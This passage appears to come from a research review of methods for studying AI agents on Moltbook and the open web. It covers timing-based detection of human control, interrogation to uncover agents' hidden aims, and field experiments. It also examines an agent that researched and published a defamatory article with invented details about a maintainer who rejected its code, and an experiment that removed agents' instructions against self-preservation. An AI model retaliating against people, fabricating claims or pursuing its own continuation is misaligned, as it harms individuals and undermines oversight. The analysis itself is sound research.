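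Li may still be right that people were behind much of the viral content, for a reason that doesn't depend on timing. Astral Codex Ten warned that any particularly interesting post might be human-initiated, even if most posts are not. If people ordered 5 percent of all posts, and those posts were 20 times as likely as others to go viral because somebody had designed them to, ordered posts would make up 51 percent of the viral ones. Viral posts and the rest of the forum are therefore poor guides to each other.

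### What regular timing can establish

Lewis accepts that heartbeat timing is informative about automation across a population, but argues that regularity "can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." Hardly anyone would post by hand exactly on the half-hour, day and night, for a week. Irregular timing, however, has many possible causes besides a human ordering the post. A mention or an outside event can wake an agent between heartbeats, a rate limit can delay its post until a retry succeeds, and its owner can shut down the laptop it runs on or run out of paid model use.

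This asymmetry would leave Li with a lower bound on automation and no reliable estimate of human control. The 54.8 percent would be agents whose timing doesn't show whether their posts were scheduled or ordered by a human.

Lewis also uses speed as a sign of automation. An agent called eudaemon_0 wrote 310 posts and 6,224 comments over eleven calendar days, and 19 percent of the gaps between its comments were shorter than a second. Two of those comments, 704 and 763 characters long, arrived less than a millisecond apart, which is faster than anyone could type them. Li's method would miss this evidence because it ignores comments and discards the shortest gaps between posts.

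But such signatures show only that a program submitted the text, so Lewis goes too far in saying they rule out human puppeteering. A person could have written both comments in advance, or told the agent to reply to twenty threads and make a particular argument in each. Writing thousands of comments in advance would take a great deal of work, so prewritten text is unlikely to explain eudaemon_0's whole output. Telling the agent to argue a point would take much less work. Lewis notes that eudaemon_0 posted mostly about trust between agents and that its job was to build a security tool for its user in the same area.

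Some orders also leave the content entirely to the agent. S1nth, another agent quoted by Lewis, wrote that its owner had told it to "go post and shit" while he scrolled on his phone. If that is true, a human decided when the agent would post and the agent decided what to say. The post's timing might reveal the order, but it would be wrong to then label the post human-written.

Luo and colleagues tried a broader set of timing clues. They marked an agent as possibly human-controlled if it met at least three of four conditions:

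- fewer than 10 percent of its posts came between midnight and 8 a.m. US Eastern time
- it was silent for more than 12 hours at a stretch
- its hourly post counts were among the most uneven tenth
- more than 90 percent of its posts fell on a weekend

On the same sample, this definition of suspicious timing marked 942 agents, while the CoV threshold marked more than twice as many, 2,142. Both definitions are reasonable, but neither team could check its results against known cases.

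The four conditions can misclassify agents. An operator in Singapore who dictates posts in the afternoon is active during the American night, so the overnight test would tend to miss that a human ordered them. The weekend test is unreliable in data that cover only the launch week. January 31 was a Saturday and one of the busiest days so far, and an agent that joined that day and posted five times before the shutdown would have posted only on a weekend, however it was run.

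Luo and colleagues also cite the nearly even spread of posts over the day as evidence that most posting was automated. Their measure, normalised entropy, equals 1 when every hour has the same number of posts, and the site scored 0.984. But a score this high can hide a large daily dip, since a forum that was half as busy for eight hours of every day would score 0.986. Human operators in several time zones could also produce an even total while each of them slept at night.

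### Asking the agent

A moderator can try to resolve these ambiguities by questioning the agent. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Bot-Mod, a system that questions agents to detect hidden aims. It considers five possible intentions: ordinary participation, disguised promotion, pushing a political or ideological view, extracting information, and spam. A language model first estimates the probability of each from the agent's post, and Bot-Mod then asks up to three fixed questions.

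The method calculates how likely the moderating model would be to give the same answer when playing an agent with each of the five intentions. It corrects for answers that are common under a given role anyway, then updates the probability of each intention. It ignores whether the answer sounds honest, because a malicious agent may have instructions to sound honest. Suppose the post suggests a 70 percent chance of ordinary participation and a 30 percent chance of disguised promotion, and the answer is four times as likely from a promoter as from an ordinary participant. The odds of promotion become 120 to 70, a probability of about 63 percent. Questioning ends once the probabilities settle.

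Al-Lawati and colleagues tested this on agents with assigned intentions, placed in discussions modelled on seven Moltbook communities, so they knew the right answers, which Li did not. Bot-Mod reached a composite F1 score of 0.736, and 0.684 on cases unlike those used to calibrate it. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases. These scores were 22 and 14 percent higher, respectively, than those of the best competing method, but Bot-Mod still made many mistakes. Agents with real operators may also hide their aims better than agents built for a test.

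Bot-Mod also looks for an agent's aim, which is a different question from Li's. An operator can order a sincere post about gardening, and an agent can start promoting a product because its standing instructions include a general sales role. Bot-Mod would look for a sales aim in both cases, but the result wouldn't directly show who ordered the post. A researcher could instead write questions about the post's origin, such as whether anyone had asked for it today. The agent might answer truthfully, but it might also have no record of a request, or invent one.

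Questioning an agent also interferes with it. The question and the answer enter the agent's context, and the agent may save them to memory and write differently afterwards. If the agent tells its operator that someone is asking about its instructions, the operator may change those instructions or answer in the agent's place. A site's moderators may accept these effects to stop an agent from collecting passwords. Researchers studying undisturbed behaviour would have to finish their observations before asking any questions.

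### Owners who influence agents without ordering posts

Luo and colleagues mainly studied whether agents resemble their owners. Moltbook links agents to their owners' X accounts, so the researchers could match 10,659 agents with the people who had claimed them. They compared each agent's posts with up to ten of its owner's recent tweets on 43 features, including topics, moral vocabulary, mood, sentence length and use of capitals.

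On 37 of the 43, higher-scoring owners tended to have higher-scoring agents. The correlations were small, with a median of 0.067, where 1 is a perfect match in rank. They were strongest for capital letters (0.174) and cryptocurrency (0.166). Randomly pairing agents with other people's tweets removed the effect, so it isn't just because people and agents across the site have similar interests. The correlations are too weak to reliably identify an agent's owner.

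If the resemblance came from owners writing the posts themselves, it should shrink when researchers remove the accounts that look hand-operated, but it hardly did. Of the 37 correlations, 36 remained statistically significant without the 942 agents that met three of the four timing conditions, and 32 did without the 2,142 agents with a CoV above 1.0. The five that lost significance had been among the weakest. The resemblance probably persisted partly because timing is bad at finding hand-operated accounts and partly because owners influence their agents in ways other than writing posts.

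One comparison modestly supports Li. When Luo and colleagues split agents at the median CoV, the irregular half resembled their owners on 32 features and the regular half on 26. More direct human involvement among the irregular agents would explain the difference. But the number of posts could also explain it, because an agent with more posts can reach a higher CoV, and more posts make a weak resemblance easier to detect.

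The content of some posts suggests that owners did not order them. A language model flagged 14 percent of posts as revealing private information about the owner, such as a job, a city, debts or an illness, that was not in the agent's public profile. The researchers checked a sample of these flags and found that 12 percent were wrong. A second model rated 47 percent of the flagged posts as negative or mocking. Few people would tell an agent to publish their money troubles in that tone, though some owners may have found such posts funny, and some of the troubles may have been invented.

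Luo and colleagues think agents pick up their owners' habits mainly through everyday conversations and files. They point out that the resemblance persisted among the half of agents with no public profile text, where 33 of the 37 correlations held. Agents that resembled their owners in one respect also tended to resemble them in others. But an agent with an empty profile can still have a detailed SOUL.md, and one page describing the owner's interests, opinions and preferred style would make the agent resemble its owner in every respect. The researchers could not see those files and acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation.

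An operator can influence what an agent posts about without changing when it posts. Suppose an operator writes in SOUL.md that her agent cares deeply about machine consciousness, then doesn't speak to it for a week. The agent posts on the subject at nearly every heartbeat, so Li's method classifies it as autonomous. Another operator gives his agent no subject but, at irregular intervals, tells it to post something. Li's method classifies that agent as human-influenced, even though it chooses every topic itself. Timing can at best be used to detect that a person ordered individual posts, but not that the operator wrote a subject into a file, because the agent reads that file on schedule.

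## Was the agent that attacked a software maintainer told to do it?

The timing of an account's posts is weak evidence of who ordered any one of them. An investigator studying a single act can sometimes also use the agent's other work, its personality file and its operator's version of events. All of these became public after an agent attacked a volunteer programmer by name in February 2026, but they don't settle whether someone told it to.

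### The refusal and the article

The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He had found a small change that might make it faster, measured the gain, and written the change up as a practice task for new contributors. On February 10, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted code for the change on GitHub, where matplotlib is developed. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent that went by MJ Rathbun.

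Shambaugh rejected the code. Matplotlib requires that any new code involve a human who understands the changes, as he explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. An article of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's blog, accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It used his contribution history and personal information from elsewhere on the web, and presented invented details as fact. The agent posted a link to the article under the rejected code.

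The article's main charge was hypocrisy. *Two Hours of War* (2026), Rathbun's second post, complains that Shambaugh's 25 percent speed-up had been accepted and "my 36% speedup" had not. But Shambaugh had measured the 36 percent himself. The agent's submission, partly preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, credits the figure to the benchmarks in the original task.

Accounts of the timing differ. According to the agent's second post, everything from the submission to the public fight took two hours. Malik reports in *When AI Fights Back* that Shambaugh closed the request after about 40 minutes and that the link to the article appeared about five hours later, at 05:23 UTC on February 11. If Malik is right, an operator had plenty of time to hear about the refusal and send an instruction.

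There are four main explanations, though the last two shade into each other.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it strongly | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the article, alone or with a chatbot | Breaks for sleep, and little sign of an agent running the account | 59 hours of activity, day and night |
| The operator ordered the article | A message asking for it, sent before publication | The operator's denial, but no message log |
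| Standing instructions encouraged it | The personality file as it stood on February 11 | A copy released about a week later |
| The agent chose it with little steering | A mild file, no relevant messages, and a history of who edited what | The same copy, with no edit history |

### Could a person have written it?

According to 404 Media's early report, *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*, nobody could tell from public information whether Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a human pretending to be one. Activity data that Shambaugh later published make a human pretender unlikely. The account was active at regular intervals from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, which hardly anyone could keep up by hand, and it published its article attacking Shambaugh eight hours into that stretch.

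His other arguments are weaker. He says the research and the long posts came too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand, but a person could write 1,100 words in five hours. The headings, bold type and em-dashes suggest that a language model wrote the text, but a person could have pasted it from a chatbot.

The second post contains better evidence, because it lists dull technical mistakes. The agent couldn't find GitHub's command-line program until it used the full path, posted a link with the wrong address and had to replace it, and saved the article in two folders because it was unsure which one the website used. A person pretending to be an agent could have invented these details, but would have had little reason to.

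Shambaugh gives a 5 percent chance that Rathbun was a person posing as an AI agent, which seems reasonable. He supports this possibility with an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54 percent of activity on Moltbook. That figure appears to be the share of accounts that Li found to have irregular posting times, which has little bearing on whether Rathbun was a person.

### Did the operator order it?

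The activity data hardly help answer this question, because an agent can run for 59 hours whether or not its operator sends it an order in the seventh hour. Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but he thought the plot mostly reflected when American users were awake, since the agent was often responding to other people.

The remaining evidence is the operator's own account, posted anonymously on the agent's blog about six days after the article appeared. Posting there showed control of the blog, but not that the statement was true. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* and other press reports relay the same statement, so they don't independently confirm it.

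The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent was to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. It ran scheduled jobs to check for mentions and respond to comments, and it had instructions to blog frequently about its work and its dealings on GitHub. The operator's messages were short, and when the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

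The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it went up. (One sentence of the denial, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator almost certainly left out a "not".)

An anonymous denial is weak evidence that the operator didn't order the article. Suppose a reader starts out thinking an order is as likely as not, and that 95 percent of operators who hadn't ordered such an article would deny ordering it, as would 80 percent of those who had. The denial then multiplies the odds of no order by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the probability from 50 to 54 percent. The true effect could be even smaller, because an anonymous operator risks little by lying.

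The operator admitted to telling the agent not to ask and to supervising it very little. These admissions are more believable because they are embarrassing, but someone hiding an order might also confess to carelessness, since it is the lesser fault.

A comment from the agent offers some support. Before the operator came forward, the agent wrote that its guidance to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the incident. The operator also says the correction came after the article, but that it consisted entirely of "you should act more professional". The comment is also muddled, and in it the agent seems to say that it deployed itself. Shambaugh first advised against relying on the comment much, but later listed it as evidence that the agent had acted alone. His first judgment was better, because the agent may have invented this account of its past.

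Evidence about motive modestly favours the view that the operator didn't order the attack. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, and there was little reason to expect the article to go viral. An operator hoping to cause trouble would probably have tried again, though one who was briefly annoyed by the refusal might still have told the agent to retaliate. A cryptocurrency called RATHBUN gave the operator a possible financial motive, but it appeared an hour or two after the story became popular on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists created it.

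The agent's message log could have shown whether the operator ordered the article. But the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Shambaugh had asked for the agent to be shut down, which didn't require deleting its files. An operator who had ordered the article would have had a reason to destroy the log, but so would an innocent one who feared being identified.

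Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without the operator ordering or approving the article, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 percent chance that there was no agent. But in the introduction to each of his posts, he states as fact that the agent acted "autonomously".

His odds favour no order over an order by nearly four to one. There is little evidence to distinguish the two explanations, so the estimate depends heavily on how common each kind of attack is. Suppose ten agents attack someone unprompted after having code refused, and three others attack on their operators' orders. A randomly chosen attack then has a 77 percent chance of being unprompted. If the numbers are three and ten instead, the chance is 23 percent. Nobody knows either number, so 75 percent is a defensible guess, but a reader with different assumptions could reasonably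 arrive at 50.

### What the personality file explains

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, to call things out, not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, and "Don't stand down". A model that had just read this could plausibly treat a routine refusal as an insult.

But the file contains nothing about maintainers, rejected code or retaliation, and the text under the heading "The Only Real Rule" includes "Don't be an asshole". Much of the file resembles OpenClaw's default, which includes instructions to have opinions and be resourceful. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh suggested that those default lines and a role as a coding specialist might be enough to produce the article. The released file makes a combative reply more likely, but it contains no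 instruction to make a personal attack.

The agent also may not have been using this version on February 11. OpenClaw agents can rewrite SOUL.md, and the operator released no history of changes. A post on the agent's blog contains nearly the same text, without the last few lines, and Shambaugh counts the match as evidence that the file is genuine. But the operator could also publish on that blog, so the operator may have supplied both copies. A dishonest operator would also want to release a file that makes the outburst look natural.

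How much the agent steered itself depends partly on who wrote the file. The operator said they did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added, and that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The agent may have added the lines after reading other agents' posts. But a person probably typed the free-speech line, because it refers to the "1st ammendment" and language models rarely misspell words like that. The file also includes an instruction to inform the user of any change, so unless the agent ignored it, an operator who read the agent's messages should have known about its edits.

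Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator supplied several lines, the agent made some changes, and nobody watched closely. That fits the evidence, although the misspellings suggest the operator contributed at least some of the combative tone.

The operator's other instructions may explain more than the personality file does. The operator had told the agent to blog about its dealings on GitHub and to answer comments without asking first, so an article about the refusal was close to what the operator had requested. Those instructions don't explain why the agent researched Shambaugh and attacked his character. If nobody specifically ordered the attack, it falls somewhere between a post on a topic the standing instructions name and a post that follows only from a general role.

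Researchers could test part of this by giving the released file and a similar refusal to several models, perhaps 200 times each, with and without the line "Don't stand down". If a model wrote a personal attack in 40 of the 200 runs, the file would look like a sufficient explanation. If it wrote none in 200 runs, its true rate in that setup would probably be below about 1.5 percent. The test couldn't recreate the incident exactly, because the operator switched between models from several companies and it isn't known which one wrote the article. Even a rate of one in a thousand could produce an incident if enough agents had their code refused.

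### What one case can show

Even if the operator ordered the attack, the incident shows that a language model can write a researched attack on a private individual and that ordinary agent software can publish it on the web. Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario doesn't ultimately matter, because personal harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace either way.

He is right about harassment. But the difference matters to anyone studying what agents do when left alone. He estimates a 25 percent chance that a person wrote, ordered or approved the article. If so, it is not an example of an agent attacking someone unprompted.

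The case also can't show how often agents attack maintainers who refuse their code, without a count of the agents that were refused and did nothing hostile. Rathbun's own history would be a start, because it also submitted code to other projects. If maintainers had refused 30 of its contributions before February 11 and it had attacked none of those maintainers, the matplotlib article would look rare even for this agent. Later refusals are less useful for comparison, because by then the operator had told it to be more professional.

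We can't work out from news coverage how many such attacks have happened, because whether an attack reaches the news depends partly on its target. Shambaugh describes himself as a "uniquely well-prepared" target. He recognised that an AI agent had written the article, already knew how OpenClaw worked, and had time to start drafting a public reply the same day. Someone maintaining a small project alone might have assumed that an angry person wrote the article, or never have found it. We would expect to hear about one attack if there had been 20, each with a 5 percent chance of making the news, but also if there had been only one and it was certain to make the news.

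Reporting can also distort the evidence. A program that attacks someone unprompted makes a better story than a person using a program to insult someone, and Malik states flatly that no human told the agent to do it. Ars Technica withdrew its article on the incident, which contained quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. A collection of such stories would probably overstate how dramatic agents' behaviour is and how often they act without orders.

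To estimate a rate, researchers would need to choose cases before knowing their outcomes. They could, for example, randomly sample 1,000 refused contributions from accounts known to belong to agents and record what each agent published over the following week.

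## Placing the researchers' own agents on a live platform

In the Shambaugh case, nobody could establish which version of SOUL.md the agent was using when the article appeared. Researchers who run their own agents know which version is in use, because they wrote the file and can stop the agent from editing it. If they put those agents on a public site, the agents operate among other people's agents. A field experiment therefore falls between a closed simulation and passive observation.

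Assigning conditions also supports stronger causal claims. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026), a passive study of Moltbook, states that its reply links "show conversational association, not causal intent". A hostile post may provoke hostile replies or attract agents that already write that way. A researcher who controls an agent can have it post in a hostile tone on randomly chosen days and compare the replies with those from other days.

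### Thirteen agents, one change each

Wilson and colleagues gave their thirteen agents on Moltbook the same checklist. Every 20 minutes, a timer woke each agent, which then had to answer comments on its own posts, read the 25 newest posts on the site, comment on three of them, upvote and follow as it saw fit, and write a post if it had something to say. The researchers had scripted much of what the agents did, and were testing how much the agents would differ in carrying it out.

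In the personality experiment, the SOUL.md files had instructions for Oracle to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph, Explainer to give complete answers, Contrarian to offer the view nobody else had voiced, and Mirror to match the tone of whoever it was talking to. The operating rules in AGENTS.md varied in whether agents could act freely or had to check each action first, and in whether they could keep notes between sessions or had to start afresh. The model experiment used the default files with four models.

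The researchers measured the average length of posts and comments, the number of question marks and disagreement phrases per 100 sentences, and the number of boards each agent used. They counted "but" and "actually" as disagreement phrases, along with "I disagree".

| Agent | Words | Questions | Disagreement | Boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 91.9 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | 9.3 | 0 | 3.2 | 5 |
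| Explainer | 261.5 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Contrarian | 122.1 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Mirror | 84.3 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 215.9 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 190.9 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 95.6 | 0 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144.5 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Maverick (free, keeps notes) | 89.0 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Drifter (free, no notes) | 66.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Sentinel (cautious, keeps notes) | 84.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4 |
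| Ghost (cautious, no notes) | 93.2 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 11 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that personality has the largest effect, citing a 28-fold range in average length. That range depends on Oracle, an agent whose personality file asked for single sentences. Without Oracle, the longest average among the personality agents is 3.1 times the shortest, compared with 2.3 times among the four models and 1.4 times among the agents with different rules. The researchers also chose how much the personalities differed, and if they had written four milder files, the choice of model might have mattered more.

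Oracle's file also forbade questions, and Oracle asked none. Results like this show that agents followed their files for a week among strangers. The GPT agent also asked no questions, which is more surprising because nothing in its files discouraged them.

The researchers write that the model had little effect on how many boards an agent used, and they attribute the default agent's wide range of boards to its instructions. But the four agents in the model experiment had the same files as the default agent, and two of them never left the "general" board. Since the files were the same, the difference must come from the model, the wording of the wake-up prompt or chance.

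The wake-up prompts also complicate the experiment on rules. All four of those agents disagreed less than the default agent, even Maverick, whose file encouraged it to take positions. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the changes in AGENTS.md, but the prompts also differed. They directed these agents to their operating rules and the default agent to SOUL.md, which contains the line "Have opinions."

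Ghost's result is the oddest, because its rules discouraged joining new boards and it used more boards than any other agent. The researchers suggest that without memory it couldn't settle into familiar places. But Drifter also had no memory, and it used only five boards. The agents without memory may still have had some, because OpenClaw kept a running conversation for each agent across sessions. The researchers wiped the memory files, but unless they also cleared that conversation, Ghost could still read about its earlier visits.

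### Restarts, shortened memory and a single week

Waking every 20 minutes would give each agent 504 sessions in a week, but the agents had about 400. When the server ran short of resources or an agent reached a rate limit, the researchers restarted sessions by hand, sometimes at a faster or slower pace, to keep the totals near their target. Readers therefore can't draw conclusions about the agents from the number of sessions, and agents with equal totals may have run under different conditions.

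If one agent stalls overnight and the researchers run its missed sessions the next afternoon, it will have read more afternoon posts than the other agents, and this could affect which boards it comments on. A published list of restarts would let readers drop the affected days and see whether the results change. Rate limits and failed verification puzzles also make the number of effective sessions uncertain.

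Another weakness is that OpenClaw automatically shortens an agent's memory. When the conversation fills the available space, the program replaces older parts with a summary, which may abruptly change the agent's behaviour. The space was 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) for the Gemini and Claude agents, 130,000 for Qwen and 128,000 for GPT. If each session added 4,000 tokens, the Claude agents' first summary would come after 50 sessions and the GPT agent's after 32. Some of the apparent difference between models could therefore come from how often each agent lost details.

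Wilson and colleagues logged these events so that an analysis could adjust for them, but the adjustment could introduce another error. An agent that writes long comments fills its memory sooner, so adjusting for the summaries could remove part of the effect of its personality.

The researchers also acknowledge that a week is too short to see agents build reputations or adapt to a community's norms. A longer study would help with that, but it would still have only one copy of each agent. The researchers could have run four copies of each agent for 100 sessions apiece, with about the same total number of sessions as in their study, to see how much identical agents differ.

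### Six agents with a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks, from late March to mid-June, without giving them a task. The agents used OpenClaw with four different models. They talked with one another and with people on Discord, and could also publish on the web. The project was closer to a deployment than to an experiment, because the researchers changed the system for the whole group during the run and kept no agents unchanged for comparison.

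Each use of a model drew on a budget, and an agent that ran out of money would stop, which the researchers treated as death. The starting balance was $600. No agent earned enough to keep itself going, so from May 9 the researchers provided a basic income of $15 a day. In mid-June, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami. This was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own, and it equaled eight hours of basic income.

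The researchers wanted to see whether agents would act to keep themselves running, but OpenClaw's default instructions discouraged this. The instructions described the agent as a personal assistant, included the line "You have no independent goals", ruled out self-preservation and acquiring resources, and told the agent to stay silent when idle. In late April, the researchers removed these instructions and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. They also replaced the labels "Assistant" and "User" with "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts the agents read.

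The number of messages that the researchers counted as spontaneous then rose steeply. The old instructions may have been suppressing them, or the new description may have encouraged them. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate behaviour that emerged by itself from the effect of this reframing. The researchers also changed the agents' memory at about that time by merging separate conversations into one record.

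Even so, the default text matters for other studies. Shapira and colleagues found that their OpenClaw agents seldom acted unprompted. If their version contained the same line about having no goals, the agents may have been passive partly because they were following it. An agent without that line is still being directed, because "artificial life" is also a role that somebody wrote into its standing instructions.

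### When a message counts as spontaneous

Masumori and colleagues class a Discord message as a reaction if someone else wrote in the preceding 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. This rule is easy to apply to thousands of messages, but it doesn't account for their content. If a person asks an agent at 9:00 whether a website is working, and nobody else writes before the agent answers at 9:20, the answer is classed as spontaneous.

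| Time | The agent's message | 5-minute window | 15-minute window | 30-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:03 | "Yes, it's working" | Reaction | Reaction | Reaction |
| 9:12 | A poem about rain | Spontaneous | Reaction | Reaction |
| 9:22 | "I checked again, and the site is down" | Spontaneous | Spontaneous | Reaction |
| 10:10 | A link to a new essay | Spontaneous | Spontaneous | Spontaneous |
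| | **Spontaneous messages** | **3 of 4** | **2 of 4** | **1 of 4** |

The same morning counts as 75, 50 or 25 percent spontaneous, depending on the time window. Judging by content, the poem and the essay were the agent's own idea, so the correct count is two of four. The 15-minute rule also gives two, but only because two errors cancel out. It counts the poem as a reaction and the second report on the website as spontaneous.

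The rule also depends on how busy the channel is. Suppose other participants send *n* messages a day at random times, unrelated to when the agent writes. Since 15 minutes is 1/96 of a day, the chance that none arrived in the 15 minutes before a given message is

*P* = e^(−*n*/96)

If messages from others fell from 240 a day to 60, the share of the agent's messages counted as spontaneous would rise from 8 percent to 54 percent, even if the agent behaved exactly as before. These figures are only a rough guide because real conversations come in bursts. But the total number of messages fell after May 9, which could partly explain why the spontaneous share stayed high.

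Reporting the share for several time windows would show how much the conclusion depends on the window chosen. The researchers also have the agents' full transcripts, so they could check what prompted a sample of messages. In a separate analysis of whether the agents' writing grew more distinct, they selected text that no incoming message had triggered, so they didn't need a time window.

### When treated agents talk to untreated ones

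Masumori and colleagues' six agents were all talking to one another. If the researchers had removed the default instructions from only three and used the other three as a comparison, the change could have affected the comparison group too. This effect, called spillover, violates a standard assumption of experiments, that each subject's outcome depends only on the condition that subject received.

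Suppose ten agents share a Discord server, and each starts four conversations a day. Researchers remove the default instructions from five of them, and those five now start ten each. The other five read the extra messages, find more to talk about, and start six each. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 10 − 6 = 4 conversations a day per agent, although the first group's rate rose by six.

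*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a video platform, predicts that spillover will shrink the measured effect in this way. Among agents, spillover could also inflate the effect. OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md encourages agents to stay silent in a group chat if someone has already answered or the conversation is flowing without them. If the talkative agents caused the others to drop from four conversations a day to two, the measured effect would be eight conversations a day.

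*Experimenting with Networks* (Chandrasekhar and Jackson, 2025) describes an extreme case in which information given to one subject reaches everyone, leaving no untreated group however many subjects the researchers recruit. Something similar happened in OpenLife when one agent exposed a fraudulent job marketplace and the group flagged it for everyone. If the researchers had been testing a fraud warning on one agent, the other five would soon have had it too.

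Wilson and colleagues' agents also encountered one another. Gautam and colleagues' archive for that spring shows a median of roughly 20,000 posts a day. At that rate, the 25 newest posts cover less than two minutes, so agents activated at the same time would have seen nearly the same list. If two agents each chose three posts at random from the same 25, they would have a 33 percent chance of choosing at least one in common.

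The paper reproduces a conversation between the Sonnet and GPT agents about what persists when a memory keeps changing. The Sonnet agent suggested it might be the memory's name. The GPT agent proposed the route used to retrieve the memory, and the Sonnet agent replied that this was a better account. That reply counts towards the Sonnet agent's averages, though the GPT agent prompted it.

Spillover on Moltbook may usually be small. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) compared agents' posts before and after they commented on someone else's post, and found that the later posts were no closer to it in meaning than the earlier ones. This is reassuring for a study of what agents post about, but less so for Wilson and colleagues' study, which also counted comments, because an agent can respond closely to another within a thread and then return to its usual subjects.

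The usual remedy is to assign treatments to whole communities instead of individual agents. Researchers could set up 20 Discord servers with ten agents each and change the agents' instructions on ten of them. Treated and untreated agents would never meet. But agents on the same server would influence one another, so 200 agents would provide less information than 200 independent ones. If the correlation between agents on the same server is 0.3, the effective sample size is 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 54.

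Separate communities are also hard to find on an existing site. Chandrasekhar and Jackson point out that even neighbouring villages may have ties to each other or experience the same shocks. Moltbook's boards are much less separate than villages, since an agent that reads the newest posts sees posts from all the boards together.

Another drawback of complete separation is that it usually makes the spillover itself difficult to estimate, as *Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design* (2026) notes. Researchers who want to measure spillover could treat no agents on some servers, half on others and all on the rest. If untreated agents start four conversations a day on the servers with no treated agents and six on the half-treated ones, the spillover is two conversations a day.

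Researchers can also stagger the start, changing one group of agents in the first week, another in the second, and so on. Agents still waiting serve as the comparison, and a change to the site is less likely to coincide with every group's start. But the waiting agents can read what the changed ones write. The effects of a change can also persist, which makes it hard to switch an agent back and use it as a comparison again. *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (2025) describes methods that assume such effects last no longer than a fixed time. That assumption is risky for an agent with a memory file, because a sentence saved in the first week may remain until something deletes it.

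### Planted agents in other people's data

Researchers' agents also leave posts that other researchers later collect. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) disguised their agents as ordinary Moltbook participants to see whether the forum could solve problems collectively. The agents posted 2,158 difficult exam questions, 103 school maths problems with the necessary facts spread over several comments, and 50 counting games. Only 35 of the exam questions received any comments. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, by some of the same researchers, added 45 posts asking for recommendations of influential agents and notable posts.

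The 2,311 posts from *Superminds Test* would make up less than 0.1 percent of Gautam and colleagues' archive, so they would hardly affect an average over the whole site. They matter more in a search for unusual behaviour. A researcher looking for games that agents had invented could find 50 invitations to take turns counting, all written by a university team. Gautam and colleagues describe the archive as a record of "naturalistic, unscripted" communication, but that description doesn't fit these posts.

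Li and colleagues argue that the disguise kept their agents from altering the forum's natural dynamics. However, a disguised post takes up as much space in the feed as a labelled one. The posts also seem to have been atypical, since only 1.6 percent of the exam questions drew a comment, whereas Ayan found that 61.3 percent of conversational posts did. Reply rates varied over time, but a gap that large suggests agents ignored the questions partly because they were bare exam questions. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how agents respond to one another in general.

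The main argument against labelling planted agents is that a label may change how others respond to them. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested this with people on Reddit in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. They used the same software to give small awards from accounts labelled as bots and accounts presented as human. Recipients were more likely to reply privately to the accounts presented as human.

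That finding supports arguments both for and against labelling agents. A labelled agent wouldn't have received the response people give one another, but the difference also suggests that people care whether they are talking to a machine. Oda and colleagues conclude that automated accounts need clear labels, and acknowledge that their own study involved mild deception and no informed consent. They plan to list the accounts in a public Reddit post when the study is published.

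Consent is less of a concern on a forum for agents, but it still matters because people read Moltbook too, and operators pay for the text their agents write in reply to a researcher's test. A label in the account's profile might be a reasonable compromise. An agent following a checklist like Wilson and colleagues' reads the feed and would seldom open a profile to see the label, while Gautam and colleagues' collector routinely saves profiles and would record it.

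If even that could spoil an experiment, the researchers could give the archive's maintainers a sealed list of accounts and post numbers, to be opened when the study ends. Other researchers could then remove the planted posts and direct replies to them. Indirect effects would be harder to remove, such as when an agent read a planted post, saved something from it to memory, and wrote about it a week later.

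## Agents given goals on the open internet: AI Village and an App Store trial

The exam questions that Li and colleagues planted on Moltbook mainly took up other agents' attention. An agent with an email account and a broad goal can also take up people's time, because it can write to anyone whose address it finds. AI Village has run agents like this since April 2025 and publishes their chat, reasoning and memory. It is part of AI Digest, which tracks what AI systems can do and is a project of the nonprofit Sage.

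### Nineteen models and sixteen goals

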